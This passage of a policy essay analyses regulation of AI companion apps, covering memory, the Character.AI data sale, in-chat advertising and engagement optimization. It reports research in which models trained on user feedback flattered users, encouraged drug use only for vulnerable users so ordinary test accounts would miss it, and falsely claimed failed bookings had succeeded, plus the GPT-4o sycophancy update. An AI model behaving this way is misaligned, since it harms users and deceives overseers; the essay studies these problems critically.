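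The two cases belong to a longer series of disruptions. *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships* (2026) cites a compilation of 30 across several platforms, after which anxiety, stress and suicide-related language rose in Reddit communities. Several of the worse reactions were associated with a lack of support through the transition. In *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026), Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn found that no platform had deliberately designed for the end of a relationship, and they expect new safety rules to cause more such endings. Replika's change followed a regulator's intervention, so a legislature that orders companions to change overnight may hurt the users it means to protect.

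### Companions that seem to need care

De Freitas distinguishes the attachment system, which leads people to seek protection when they are distressed, from the caregiving system, which leads them to offer it when someone else appears distressed. A companion can engage both by consoling a user after a bad day and later writing that it will be lonely without her. If she leaves, she gives up a source of comfort and also seems to abandon someone in need. Operators that earn money from engagement have an incentive to use such appeals, and some apps make them when users say goodbye.

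Some users feel responsible for their companions. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) quotes a Replika user who knew that the companion was a program but worried about what would happen to her if the conversations ever stopped. The user was worried enough to avoid the app for about a day. Others have described guilt about deleting an account or leaving it idle.

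De Freitas suggests that this could draw people away from human relationships, because they give the AI care that they would otherwise give to friends or family. He expects older people who have lost relatives or pets to be especially vulnerable, along with adolescents. Experiments could test two predictions of this account. First, strengthening users' attachment should make simulated distress more effective at keeping them in the app. Second, feelings of guilt or responsibility should help explain any withdrawal from other people. The account remains a plausible hypothesis until there are results on both predictions.

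De Freitas also overstates how unusual companions are. He writes that they "uniquely" recruit the caregiving system, but his own table shows that pets and humans recruit it too. Tamagotchis, the electronic pets of the 1990s, did so with very simple graphics. They died if neglected, and Knox and colleagues note that this distressed the children who looked after them. Some versions had a gentler ending, in which the grown pet found a partner and moved away.

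A better distinction between a companion and a dog is whether the need it expresses is real. When a dog whines at the door, it has a real need, and an owner who ignores it does something wrong. When a companion writes that it is frightened of being alone, the operator's product is asking for care that, as far as anyone can show, nobody needs. Because the user is responding with real generosity to a made-up emergency, the law can intervene on the familiar ground of deception. The same ground would apply just as well to an electronic pet that begged a child to pay for its medicine.

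### Huntington's case for treating it as a relationship

Huntington draws on existing family law to explain why the state would have an interest if the evidence establishes that some users are vulnerable to operators. Family law already supports caregiving through tax credits and divides property at divorce partly to protect the spouse who gave up earnings to raise children. Staying out favors the stronger party by leaving it in charge. If legislatures do nothing about companions, operators will set the terms of the relationship alone.

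Family law has also expanded as relationships have changed. Domestic violence rules once covered only spouses and now extend to people who live together or date. In Columbia Law School's *Professor Clare Huntington '96 on AI Companions*, Huntington says that where power is unequal, the law may set ground rules before anyone is injured, as it does by licensing therapists.

Huntington gives the example of Ayrin, a 28-year-old woman living abroad for nursing school, who used ChatGPT to create a boyfriend called Leo and texted with him for hours a day. Frustrated by the limits on her plan, Ayrin began paying $200 a month and hid the charges from her husband because the couple could hardly afford them. Nobody had lied to her about what Leo was, and a notice that he was artificial would have told her nothing new. Huntington sees the attachment itself as the greater danger, and told Columbia University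 that people like Ayrin are "actually in a relationship with a tech company".

The usual criticism of family law, that intervention falls hardest on poor and minority families, has less force here because the rules would constrain companies. Huntington also argues that the state has an interest in encouraging companions if they relieve loneliness, and in limiting the damage if they make it worse.

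The analogy is weakest for friendship, because family law mostly ignores friends, and Huntington concedes that a companion may resemble a friend more than a spouse or a parent. She replies that she borrows family law's ideas, not its doctrines. A stronger reply is that friends rarely control each other. No friend can rewrite another's personality overnight or charge a monthly fee to keep the conversation going. Where a companion's operator can do those things, the reason for leaving friendship alone does not apply.

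### Pets and streamers respond too

The objection that other things also respond defeats any rule based on responsiveness alone. It is weaker against Huntington's argument, which also requires a party with power. A dog responds but has no operator. A streamer has some power over a devoted viewer, and her argument, applied consistently, would also cover a streamer who exploited it.

But a streamer answers in front of an audience and can give each viewer only a few seconds, while a companion can talk to one person all night with nobody else present. Huntington observes that abusers isolate their victims partly because isolation makes it hard for others to notice what is happening. It is just as hard for friends and relatives to notice what happens in a private chat. The closest human parallel is someone a platform pays to chat privately with lonely customers, and a consistent rule would cover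 that person too.

A duty to respond properly when a user mentions suicide does not require her to have a relationship with the companion, since she may mention it in their first conversation. Audits that De Freitas cites found that companion apps often respond inappropriately to depression, anxiety and thoughts of self-harm. Product liability could support such a duty. The legal scholar Ayelet Gordon-Tapiero, whose proposal is summarized in The Regulatory Review, argues that AI firms should owe a duty of care, so that users could sue over defective design or missing warnings. Liability would depend on whether the harm was foreseeable, which is easier to prove than a relationship.

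### A relationship on one side only

The other objection is that there is no relationship to regulate, because only the user is attached. Huntington agrees that the user has only the illusion of being loved, but she starts from the user's experience because that is where the benefits and injuries occur. Scientific American describes a man it calls Mike, whose companion Anne disappeared when the app Soulmate shut down in 2023. He told a researcher, "I hope she can come back," and his loss did not depend on whether Anne had felt anything for him.

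However, the user's experience of a relationship isn't enough to justify regulation. A fan may feel that she has a relationship with a singer, but nobody thinks the singer should need a regulator's permission to retire. Huntington's argument also depends on the operator's control over what the user is attached to. When both are present, one-sidedness makes the user's position worse. In *Louth v Diprose*, the solicitor was easy to exploit because only he was in love.

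One-sidedness changes what the law has to weigh. A divorce court must be fair to two people, either of whom may be hurt. If a user wants to delete her companion without an argument, the operator may lose a subscription, but on present evidence the companion has no feelings to weigh against letting her go.

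## Whether it matters that a companion remembers and adapts to one user

Most AI companions keep a record of each user, though a program could respond sympathetically without keeping any record after the user closes the app. The argument for special rules depends less on whether a companion remembers than on who holds the record and what else they do with it.

### How companion memory works

The transcript is usually the largest part of the record. Character.AI stores every exchange on its servers, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026). A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so an app cannot feed it three years of conversation before each reply. Software has to pick out the few saved notes that seem useful for that reply.

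Suppose that on Monday a user tells her companion that she stopped drinking in March and finds Fridays after work the hardest. A language model condenses this into a note. On Friday she writes, "Awful week. What should I do tonight?" To find relevant notes, the software converts her message into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and compares it with a similar list for each note. A search for matching words would miss the note about drinking because her message does not mention alcohol.

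Commercial operators rarely publish their formulas, but Park, O'Brien and colleagues described a simple one in *Generative Agents* (2023), for which they built a small town of simulated characters. They gave each memory a score:

score = recency + importance + relevance

Each part runs from 0 to 1. Recency falls by 0.5% for every hour since the software last used the memory, importance is a language model's rating of how much it matters, and relevance is the similarity between the two lists of numbers. With invented but plausible values for importance and relevance, two of the user's notes would compare like this on Friday evening:

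| Note | Recency | Importance | Relevance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday: stopped drinking in March, Fridays are hardest | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 2.32 |
| Thursday: liked a pasta recipe | 0.89 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 1.59 |

The app selects the older note and adds it to the model's input, and the companion suggests that the user watch a film and call her sister. Without the note, the same model might have suggested cocktails.

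A note can also contain something the user never said. She may have told the app that she stopped drinking, but "lonely at weekends" or "responds well to reassurance" would be a guess from her behavior. Such guesses can be accurate. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) tested whether language models could infer traits such as location, income and sex from people's Reddit posts, and the best model's first guess was right up to 85% of the time. Users can correct a stated fact if the app shows it to them, but they are unlikely to ask about a guess they don't know exists.

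A note affects only one person's conversations, while training changes the numerical weights that an app's users normally share. If the operator deletes the note, it stops influencing replies, but the deletion doesn't change the weights of a model the operator has also trained on the Monday conversation.

### Dogs, novels, feeds and friends

A dog also learns its owner's habits, but nobody can copy or search what it has learned, or sell that information to another company. A novel does not adapt to its reader, and even a children's book printed with the reader's name does not change after printing.

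Recommendation feeds are a much closer comparison. A video app might infer from what a user watches that she has stopped drinking, and use that guess to choose advertisements. But it mostly selects from posts and advertisements made by other people. A companion can write a new sentence for her, based on something she confided, and then answer her objections to it.

Human friends remember more than any of these, and some sell things to their friends. A woman who sells cosmetics at parties in her home may know which guest has just divorced. But she has few customers, and she risks losing a friend if she pushes too hard.

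A companion is unusual because a business holds the user's intimate disclosures and can use them in the same conversation in which it sells or persuades. Casino hosts do something similar when they learn about their best customers' families and troubles and text those customers offers. In 2020, Britain's Gambling Commission told operators to check that a customer's spending was affordable before giving them VIP status. Using intimate knowledge to sell or persuade can justify rules even when people do it, but a companion brings the practice to millions of ordinary users at very little cost.

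### Does knowing someone make persuasion work better?

The evidence is weaker than this comparison might suggest. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi and colleagues had 900 people debate another person or GPT-4. Some opponents received basic facts about them, such as age, education and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had these facts, the odds that people moved toward its side were 81% higher than in debates between humans without such information. Without them, it was not significantly more persuasive than a human.

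The 81% is easy to misread because it reflects two differences at once, between a machine and a person and between an informed persuader and an uninformed one. Studies that compare targeted with untargeted AI messages give mixed results. In *The Potential of Generative AI for Personalized Persuasion at Scale*, Matz and colleagues (2024) found that messages ChatGPT had matched to people's psychological profiles were more persuasive, across studies with 1,788 participants in total. In *Evaluating the Persuasive Influence of Political Microtargeting with Large Language Models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) found no advantage for targeting. Among 8,587 people, targeted messages shifted opinions by 4.83 percentage points and untargeted ones by 6.20, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.226).

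The largest test used conversations instead of single messages. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence*, tested 19 models on almost 77,000 people in Britain. Personalization added less than one percentage point to the persuasive effect on average. Additional training for persuasion raised a model's effect by as much as 51%, and better instructions by up to 27%.

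These experiments mostly concerned politics, and the models knew little about the people they were talking to beyond details such as age and party. A companion may have two years of personal conversations to draw on, and a decision to renew a subscription is easier to influence than a view on taxes. Personalization could therefore matter more in a companion than in these trials. At present that is a reasonable guess, and a legislature that relied on it should say that it is a guess.

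There is even less evidence about attachment, because few experiments have varied memory on its own. *Understanding the Impact of Long-Term Memory on Self-Disclosure* (Jo, Jeong and colleagues, 2024) draws on 1,252 call logs from CareCall, a South Korean service that telephones socially isolated people, and on interviews with nine of its users. Memory made the chatbot seem more familiar, and people told it more about their health, but the researchers did not assign memory at random.

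In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues randomly varied what 981 people discussed with ChatGPT over four weeks. Those assigned personal topics became slightly lonelier than those who could discuss anything, but tended to become less emotionally dependent. This weakens the assumption that confiding in a chatbot leads to dependence, though a four-week trial can't show what happens when a chatbot remembers someone for years.

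### What data protection law already does

Privacy law restricts how a business uses people's secrets, even without proof that the business influenced anyone with them. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, an operator needs a legal basis, such as consent, for each use it makes of personal data. Stricter conditions apply to information about health or sex life, which is a large part of many companion chats. In 2022 the Court of Justice of the European Union extended that protection to facts that reveal such matters indirectly, so an operator that infers a user's drinking problem must meet the same conditions as one that asks about it.

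Users can also demand a copy of their data and, in many circumstances, its deletion. They can object to its use for direct marketing without giving a reason, and the company must then stop. The woman in the example could let her companion remember that she had stopped drinking but forbid the company to use this to sell her anything.

Italy's case against Luka, the maker of Replika, became the leading test of how these rules apply to companions. The Italian data protection authority fined the company €5 million and opened a separate investigation into how it trained its model. The European Data Protection Board's summary dates the decision to April 10, 2025, more than two years after the authority first intervened. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Italy*, Luka had not properly identified a legal basis for its various uses of data, including developing its language model. The authority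 also found that Luka had broken the rules on informing users.

Replika also had no effective age checks and let in even people who said they were under 18, as the consultancy 2B Advice reported in *Replika massively violates GDPR* (2025). Luka's appeal against the decision was pending when the authority announced the fine in May 2025.

None of these grounds depended on users' attachment to Replika. A fitness app with the same failings would have broken the same rules, which suggests that existing law can deal with much of the record-keeping problem. It deals less well with persuasion. An operator that explains its practices clearly and obtains valid consent may be able to use what a user has confided to sell them something, and lonely people may agree to a great deal to keep a companion.

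### The sale of Character.AI

The United States has no general federal privacy law, so users depend heavily on what a company has promised them. Character.AI's promises were inconsistent. The company told users in its privacy policy that "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration", but the policy also allowed a transfer if the company was sold. Smalley (2026) reported in *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* that a chatbot on the service told people who asked that it was a confidential space. The US Trustee's office, the part of the Justice Department that oversees bankruptcies, pointed out that the company had updated the policy on July 1, while it was looking for a buyer.

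After the bankruptcy filing in October 2026, the chats became part of what was for sale. At the states' urging, the court ordered the appointment of a consumer privacy ombudsman, an independent expert who advises the judge on what a sale would mean for users. Nguyen (2026), in *Keeping Kids Safe*, announced this for Oregon's attorney general. In November a coalition of 42 attorneys general objected to the proposed terms. They set out their reasons in the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026):

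- The sale covered more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. It included conversations about self-harm and eating disorders with characters that posed as therapists or doctors.
- The buyer would also receive users' internet addresses and the risk scores that Character.AI had given to people it had flagged.
- The buyer would not have to follow the old privacy policy or honor requests to delete data, and could sell the data on.

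These were allegations, but the contract signed on November 16 supported some of them. It required a court order transferring the chats without further consent, and it included no commitment from the buyer about privacy or safety after the sale. Character.AI made promises to the buyer about users' consent and age checks, but these lapsed at closing, according to Rijo (2026) in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*.

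The buyer, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, was three days old at the time. Character.AI later disclosed that Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm, was behind it (Constantin, 2026, *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*).

Smirks and Pangs won Character.ai's December auction with a bid of over $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International (2026). Disney separately won a license to some of Character.ai's intellectual property, and certain legal claims, for $20 million. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company denied that it was selling data to a data buyer. It said that chats would move with the platform so that people could keep their characters, but that minors' accounts and data would not. The court hearing on the sale was due on December 7 and 8.

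The company is right that a ban on transferring any chats would have ended millions of relationships at once, and users grieve when that happens. When a doctor sells a practice, patients' files can also pass to the new owner, who is bound by the same duty of confidentiality. The buyer of Character.AI had accepted no comparable duty in the November contract.

The company's reason also applies only to people who still use the service. Character.AI had 12 million monthly users worldwide, according to the US Trustee, so many of the 21 million American accounts must be dormant, and their owners gain nothing from a transfer. A court could let the buyer have each person's chats when that person next logs in and agrees, and order the rest deleted after a few months. Sydney Saubestre of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Smalley that users should at least have to opt in.

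Leaving out the minors' accounts helps, though it would miss a 14-year-old who had registered as an adult. It also cannot remove what the models have already learned. Character.AI trained models on users' conversations, and Jones (2026), in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, argues that deleting the stored chats would not show that they were gone from the models. The US Federal Trade Commission dealt with this problem in 2022, when it required the owner of Kurbo, a weight-loss app for children, to destroy the data it had wrongly collected and any algorithms built with it. For a companion, that remedy could also destroy the personas that adult users are attached to, so a court would need good evidence of unlawful collection before ordering it.

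### Advertising inside the conversation

A sale of the whole company is rare, but advertisers could use its users' disclosures every day. The Consumer Federation of America warned the bankruptcy court that advertising technology firms and data brokers could exploit Character.AI's chats, according to Rijo's *What the therapist bot heard* (2026).

Large operators have already moved in this direction. Meta announced that from December 2025 it would use conversations with its AI assistant to personalize advertising in most countries, excluding what people said about subjects such as health or religion. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in early 2026. It labeled the ads, placed them below the answers and said it would keep them away from topics such as mental health.

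An advertisement below an answer is easier to recognize than one inside it. On Friday evening, the companion could recommend a particular alcohol-free beer because the brewer had paid for the mention. The user would probably take this as advice from something that knew about her struggle. *GenAI Advertising* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) tested a similar design on 179 people. Participants had trouble noticing advertisements in a chatbot's replies, and they rated replies more highly when the advertisements were unlabeled. Once they learned about the advertisements, they found them manipulative and intrusive.

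In *The Limits of Artificial Companionship*, the legal scholar Mauricio Figueroa (2026) wants the law to prohibit undisclosed promotion in emotional conversations and to keep commercial and personal exchanges clearly apart. He accepts that one hidden advertisement does little economic damage, but he worries about the total effect on people's spending and on whether they can trust these conversations. He has the same concern for users who already pay for the app.

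The ban on hidden promotion would add little in principle, since consumer law in the United States and the EU already treats disguised advertising as unlawful in many settings. Separation is the more useful part of the proposal, because a label does not stop an operator from making an offer when the user feels worst. It would also have to cover the operator's own products, since a companion that suggests a paid voice call because its user sounds lonely is selling as much as one that recommends a beer.

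A legislature could instead forbid operators to use users' confidences for selling, but this would be hard to enforce. The same model reads the notes about a user and writes the reply, so nobody could easily tell whether a disclosure had influenced a later offer. An inspector can much more easily check whether offers appear in the conversation. As amended in June 2026, California's SB 1119 would combine the two approaches for children by requiring operators to prevent product advertisements during chats and barring them from using a child's data to target advertising, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026).

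### What users gain from being remembered

A rule against memory itself would be much harder to defend. The companion that knew about the drinking gave better advice than one that did not. Memory also spares people from having to explain a bereavement or a disability every time. CareCall's users told the service more about their health when it remembered them, though some worried about privacy. What they disclosed is valuable if a social worker can act on it.

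Memory can make a companion more sycophantic, meaning more likely to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. Jain, Park and colleagues tested models with real users' histories in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025). A stored profile of the user produced the largest increases in sycophancy, including 45% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. This is a reason to test companions with a full memory, since tests on new accounts alone will miss the problem.

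The case for memory is strongest where a user may be in danger. Someone might write that she is tired, mention a week later that she has given away her cat, and then ask about painkillers. Each message may look harmless, and only a system that keeps some record can connect them. Keeping that record is hard to reconcile with privacy, as SB 1119 shows. Unless a parent agrees to memory, the bill would put children's companions into an "ephemeral mode" that permanently deletes conversations within 48 hours. It would also require operators to alert parents with linked accounts when a child's account shows a substantial risk of harm. In ephemeral mode, an operator could catch an explicit threat but would probably miss a decline over several weeks.

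A short safety record, kept apart from the companion's ordinary memory, would ease the conflict. But it would be among the most sensitive data an operator held, as Character.AI's risk scores were. The law could let operators keep such a record for safety while barring them from using it in advertising or including it in a sale.

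## Whether it matters that a companion is optimized for engagement

An operator could build a companion with a warm manner and a good memory without optimizing it to keep people talking longer. Optimizing for engagement often improves the product, since people go back to things they find useful. The case for special rules rests on the times when increasing engagement doesn't serve the user's interests.

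### How optimization works

Operators can test designs on many users, train the model on users' reactions, or let a conversation adapt to one person.

Operators usually test changes with an A/B test, in which they give a new version to one random group of users, leave another group with the old version, and compare the two groups. The versions might differ in a persona's opening line or in when the app sends a notification. If the operator always keeps the version that brings more people back the next day, the app will accumulate features that bring people back, whether or not anyone knows why they work.

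Training changes the model itself. The operator collects ratings, such as a thumbs-up, or records of behavior, such as whether the user wrote again. It uses these to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict how a user will react to a reply. It then adjusts the companion to write replies that the reward model scores highly.

A language model can adapt to one person without new training. It continues the text in front of it, so if a user responds eagerly to praise, more praise becomes likely. This is only responsiveness unless something, such as earlier training, has selected for replies that keep the person talking. A model trained on millions of conversations may have learned which replies bring lonely people back, and it can apply that pattern to a new user who is lonely.

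### How a clingy reply can win

A common training objective, which *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) uses to explain why models trained on people's preferences endorse their false beliefs, has two parts:

average reward − β × drift

The reward is the reward model's score for a reply. Drift measures how far the companion's replies have moved from those of the original model, and β sets the penalty for it. Without the penalty, the companion might write strange text that scores well.

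Suppose a user tells her companion that she has quarreled with her sister. A helpful reply suggests that she call her sister tomorrow. A clingy one tells her that nobody else understands her and asks her to come back tomorrow to talk about it. The operator's reward is 1 if she returns within a day and 0 if she does not. With invented numbers, and β set at 0.02, training has this effect:

| | Helpful reply | Clingy reply |
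|---|---|---|
| Users who return within a day | 60% | 66% |
| Share of replies before training | 90% | 10% |
| Share of replies after training | 31% | 69% |

The last row follows from the formula. At its optimum, training multiplies the odds of the clingy reply by e^(difference in reward/β). Here that is e^(0.06/0.02), or about 20, so odds of 1 to 9 become about 20 to 9. The overall return rate rises from 60.6% to 64.1%, which would look like a success in an A/B test.

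Nobody told the model to come between the user and her sister. The engineers may never have read the clingy reply, and searching their messages for "manipulate" would find nothing.

A different reward would change the result. Suppose that half of the users who get the helpful reply call their sisters, compared with 30% of those who get the clingy one. If the operator counted a call as worth half a return visit, the helpful reply would score higher, 0.85 to 0.81. But the operator can't easily see calls, which happen outside the app, while its records capture return visits automatically.

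### What companies have documented

A few companies have openly described optimizing companions for engagement. Knox and colleagues note that the developers of XiaoIce, a Chinese companion with millions of users, explicitly optimized it for engagement metrics.

*Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) is an early and unusually candid account of how the companion app Chai optimized for engagement. The researchers labeled a reply as engaging if the user went on to send more messages. They trained a reward model on these labels, had the chatbot draft several replies to each message, and sent the user the one with the highest score. In tests on groups of 10,000 new users, conversation length rose by up to 70% and retention by more than 30%. These figures are dated because the underlying model was far weaker than current ones.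 The researchers also assumed that people who talk for longer find the replies captivating, but some people talk for longer because they are lonely.

Meta has since worked on a much larger scale. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) describe 15 successive versions of the model behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, and define their goal as improving engagement. They measured "breadth", roughly how regularly people used the characters, and "depth", the total engagement of those who used them at all. After the public launch, seven of eight new versions beat the existing one in week-long A/B tests. The largest gains were 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth.

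The paper's details are less damning than its stated goal. Most of the reward came from trained annotators who judged which of two replies was more engaging. Data on whether users wrote back within ten minutes played a smaller part, helping to select training examples. Meta also screened for unsafe replies and measured how well characters followed their creators' instructions, which improved a great deal. One version got better at satisfying the reward model without becoming more engaging to users. Its replies scored higher than its predecessor's 70.7% of the time on user conversations, yet depth fell by 2.9%.

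For most other apps, claims about engagement optimization are inferred from incentives. For example, *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) says that companies' incentive to increase engagement leads them to train their systems to flatter. Nie and colleagues themselves describe the development of conversational models as largely opaque.

That is plausible, but a motive does not prove what a particular company did. Flattery can also come from training. *Position* (2026), a paper that calls for models optimized for users' well-being, explains that when raters reward affirmation, models learn to conflate comforting people with agreeing with them. A company that never tracked whether users returned could therefore still produce a sycophantic companion.

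### The GPT-4o update

The best-documented failure involves a general assistant. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. The updated model flattered users, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what went wrong after the company added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Its early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Most tests before launch looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it, but some expert testers said it felt slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy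 in its release process, so it had to choose between the testers' impressions and the favorable results. It chose the results, which it later called the wrong decision.

Retention also played a part. In *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) reported for The New York Times that the rate at which users returned had become an important measure at OpenAI. Four employees told them that users in the A/B test were more likely to return daily to the winning version. OpenAI withdrew that version and went back to the March version to keep its gains in math, science and coding, even though chief executive Sam Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic.

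Training on ratings had therefore made the model more flattering, and the flattering version then did better in testing. This went against OpenAI's published guidelines, which said the model should not be sycophantic. The episode does not show that OpenAI trained ChatGPT to maximize time spent, and neither account claims it did. A law that prohibited only training on retention would not have covered the thumbs-up reward.

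OpenAI remained interested in return visits. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, told staff that the newer and safer model was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included 5% more daily users by the end of the year. The company told reporters that it aims for "healthy engagement" and that people's return shows ChatGPT is useful. That is a fair argument for a tool, but the data do not distinguish someone who returns for help with a spreadsheet from someone who has stopped talking to anybody else.

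Hill and Valentino-DeVries also found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. Cases that journalists collect can't show how often the chatbot caused the crisis, or whether the same people would have been safe with a less agreeable model.

### Earlier experiments on user feedback

In 2024, Williams, Carroll and colleagues produced a more extreme form of the problem. For *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, they trained a small model, now long out of date, on ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist that they were tempted to take drugs or steal, and gave it better ratings when it encouraged them. Despite its safety training, the model began to do this within a few rounds. In another setting, the model's booking tool failed, and the model learned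 to say that the booking had succeeded, because users could not see the error and gave better ratings when the model did not mention it.

Few real people would give a thumbs-up to a therapist who recommended drugs, so the researchers ran a version in which only 2% of the simulated users would. The model learned to recognize those users and encourage them, while giving everyone else sensible advice. This would barely change an average across all users, and an inspector with an ordinary test account would probably miss it. Adding safety examples to the training or filtering out bad conversations helped in some settings, but in others the model learned subtler manipulation.

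The experiment made targeting easy because the researchers wrote the vulnerable users' backgrounds to suggest gullibility. Another model supplied the ratings. The experiment shows what such training can produce, but not how often that happens in real products. Some evidence comes from live use. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) describes a 2025 system by Han and colleagues that learned from real users' positive reactions. The system performed better with users but also tended to game the measure, so the developers had to balance that reward against helpfulness and safety.

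### Heavy use and dependence

Whether a companion is optimized for engagement matters mainly if heavy use is harmful. Some evidence suggests that it is, but most of that evidence is correlational.

In their four-week ChatGPT study, Fang and colleagues varied whether people used text or one of two voices, and what they talked about. Participants had to talk for at least five minutes a day and averaged 5.3, though the heaviest user averaged almost 28. After adjustment for starting scores, people who spent more time were lonelier (β = 0.03) and more emotionally dependent on the chatbot (β = 0.10) at the end of the study, and they socialized less (β = −0.05).

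The researchers assigned the voices and topics at random, but participants decided how long to talk. The results on heavy use are therefore correlations, and a bad month could have caused both the loneliness and the extra conversation. The study also had no comparison group that didn't use AI. Average loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks, and the researchers acknowledge that holidays or the season could explain the drop.

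In the randomized comparison of voices, people assigned OpenAI's "engaging" voice, which was instructed to be more expressive, spent an average of 6.2 minutes a day with the chatbot, compared with about 4.4 for those assigned text. Yet at the same level of use, they were less dependent than the text group (β = −0.11), although this difference shrank with longer daily use. A design can evidently increase use without increasing dependence, so minutes of use are a poor measure of harm.

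Shi and colleagues used the same study to examine whom people wanted to confide in. Among participants assigned to personal conversations, the preference for talking to a human about personal issues fell by 10.3% over the 28 days, and the preference for AI rose by 11.6%. Neither preference changed much among those assigned to impersonal topics. This is better evidence than the correlation with time because the topics were randomly assigned. But the study measured stated preferences, which may differ from whom people actually confide in.

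Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, came closer to testing a companion's design. They directly adjusted one model's internal activity to make five versions, ranging from cold and formal to intensely friendly. They randomly assigned the versions to 2,028 British adults, who talked to them every weekday for four weeks.

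In the first session, people rated the friendlier versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap shrank to 4 points. Even so, users of the friendlier versions felt 6 points sadder when conversations ended and were more interested in future AI companionship. The friendlier versions made no detectable difference to their emotional or social health. The researchers estimate that for every 23 people given a friendlier version instead of a colder one, one additional person would come to want the AI more while liking it less.

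This pattern is a problem for operators' usual methods because a week-long test, like Meta's, would capture most of the early appeal but little of the later decline. The study also suggests a natural limit, because attachment peaked at a moderate level of friendliness and the friendliest version put people off. But the typical model released in 2025 was already fairly close to that peak, so the limit offers users little protection.

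Kirk and colleagues compared these participants with another 1,506 people who talked to the AI only once. They did not assign people to the two groups at random, and neither group went without the AI, so the study does not establish how a month of using it compares with a month without it.

A longer study, *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), surveyed 1,182 people who had chosen to use Character.AI and reached 439 of them again after an average of 12 months. People who had used the app more intensively at the start later used it more for companionship and confided in it more. Those whose use stayed high spent less time with other people in person (β = −0.17 for intensity of use) and reported lower well-being.

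The links between early use and later well-being were small, at −0.02 to −0.03 on a standardized scale. The second survey measured current use, time with other people and well-being at the same time, so it can't establish which came first. Almost 63% of the original participants dropped out, mostly because they had left the recruitment platform. Heavier users were less likely to return, so the sample may lack the people who matter most to the debate. The researchers corrected for this statistically, but that can't recover the missing users' answers. The study also didn't include anyone who had never used a companion.

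De Freitas makes the same criticism of the leading studies of whether companions replace human contact. Some trials do have a comparison group that does not use AI, and some of these are more reassuring. In one that he reviews, 183 people either talked to a companion or played word games for 21 days, and the companion had no overall effect. In another, students who received a wellness companion for six weeks became less lonely than students who did not. But in the trial by Zhao and colleagues, people who gave up AI assistants for two weeks became less lonely.

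These trials tested different products on different people, so their results do not really contradict each other. None compared a companion trained for retention with an otherwise identical one trained for something else. Such a comparison would come closest to settling the factual dispute, and the operators are best placed to run it.

### Dogs, serials, feeds and ElliQ

Selection for human appeal is much older than software. Dogs have a muscle that raises the inner eyebrow and makes their eyes look larger and sadder, and wolves mostly lack it. In 2019, Juliane Kaminski and colleagues compared the animals' facial anatomy and suggested that people's preference for this expression had shaped the muscle over thousands of years. If so, people made dogs harder to resist without planning to, much as the clingy reply was selected without anyone designing it. But selection stops shaping a dog once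 it is born, and the breeder earns nothing when the owner spends more time with it.

Writers of serial fiction adjust their work between installments. When the monthly parts of *Martin Chuzzlewit* sold poorly in 1843, Charles Dickens sent his hero to America. Serial writers also end installments at moments of danger to bring readers back. But Dickens had only sales figures to work from, and he could not write an extra page at midnight for a reader desperate for company.

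Social media platforms optimize their feeds at all three levels. They test designs, train ranking systems on users' behavior and adjust the feed to each person, and plaintiffs have sued them over the results. Engagement optimization alone therefore doesn't justify regulating companions but not feeds. A companion adds a persona that the user may be attached to, which could justify a stricter rule for companions if the rule depends on the combination of optimization and attachment.

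ElliQ, a companion robot that New York State gives to older adults, is a harder case because it is openly designed to encourage engagement, and for good reasons. The tabletop device, made by Intuition Robotics, starts conversations, remembers what its user has said, and suggests a glass of water, a short walk or a call to a relative. The state's Office for the Aging reported in 2023 that people used it more than 30 times a day and that loneliness had fallen by 95%. The office used no comparison group and had an interest in the program's success, so the 95% figure deserves little weight.

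A law against designs that increase use would apply to ElliQ almost immediately, as would a ban on unsolicited messages. Yet many of its prompts encourage people to do things away from the device. If it persuades a widow to call her daughter, the conversation has served a purpose she would probably endorse, and someone could check whether she made the call. The clingy reply in the earlier example also increases use, but it does so by making the call less likely.

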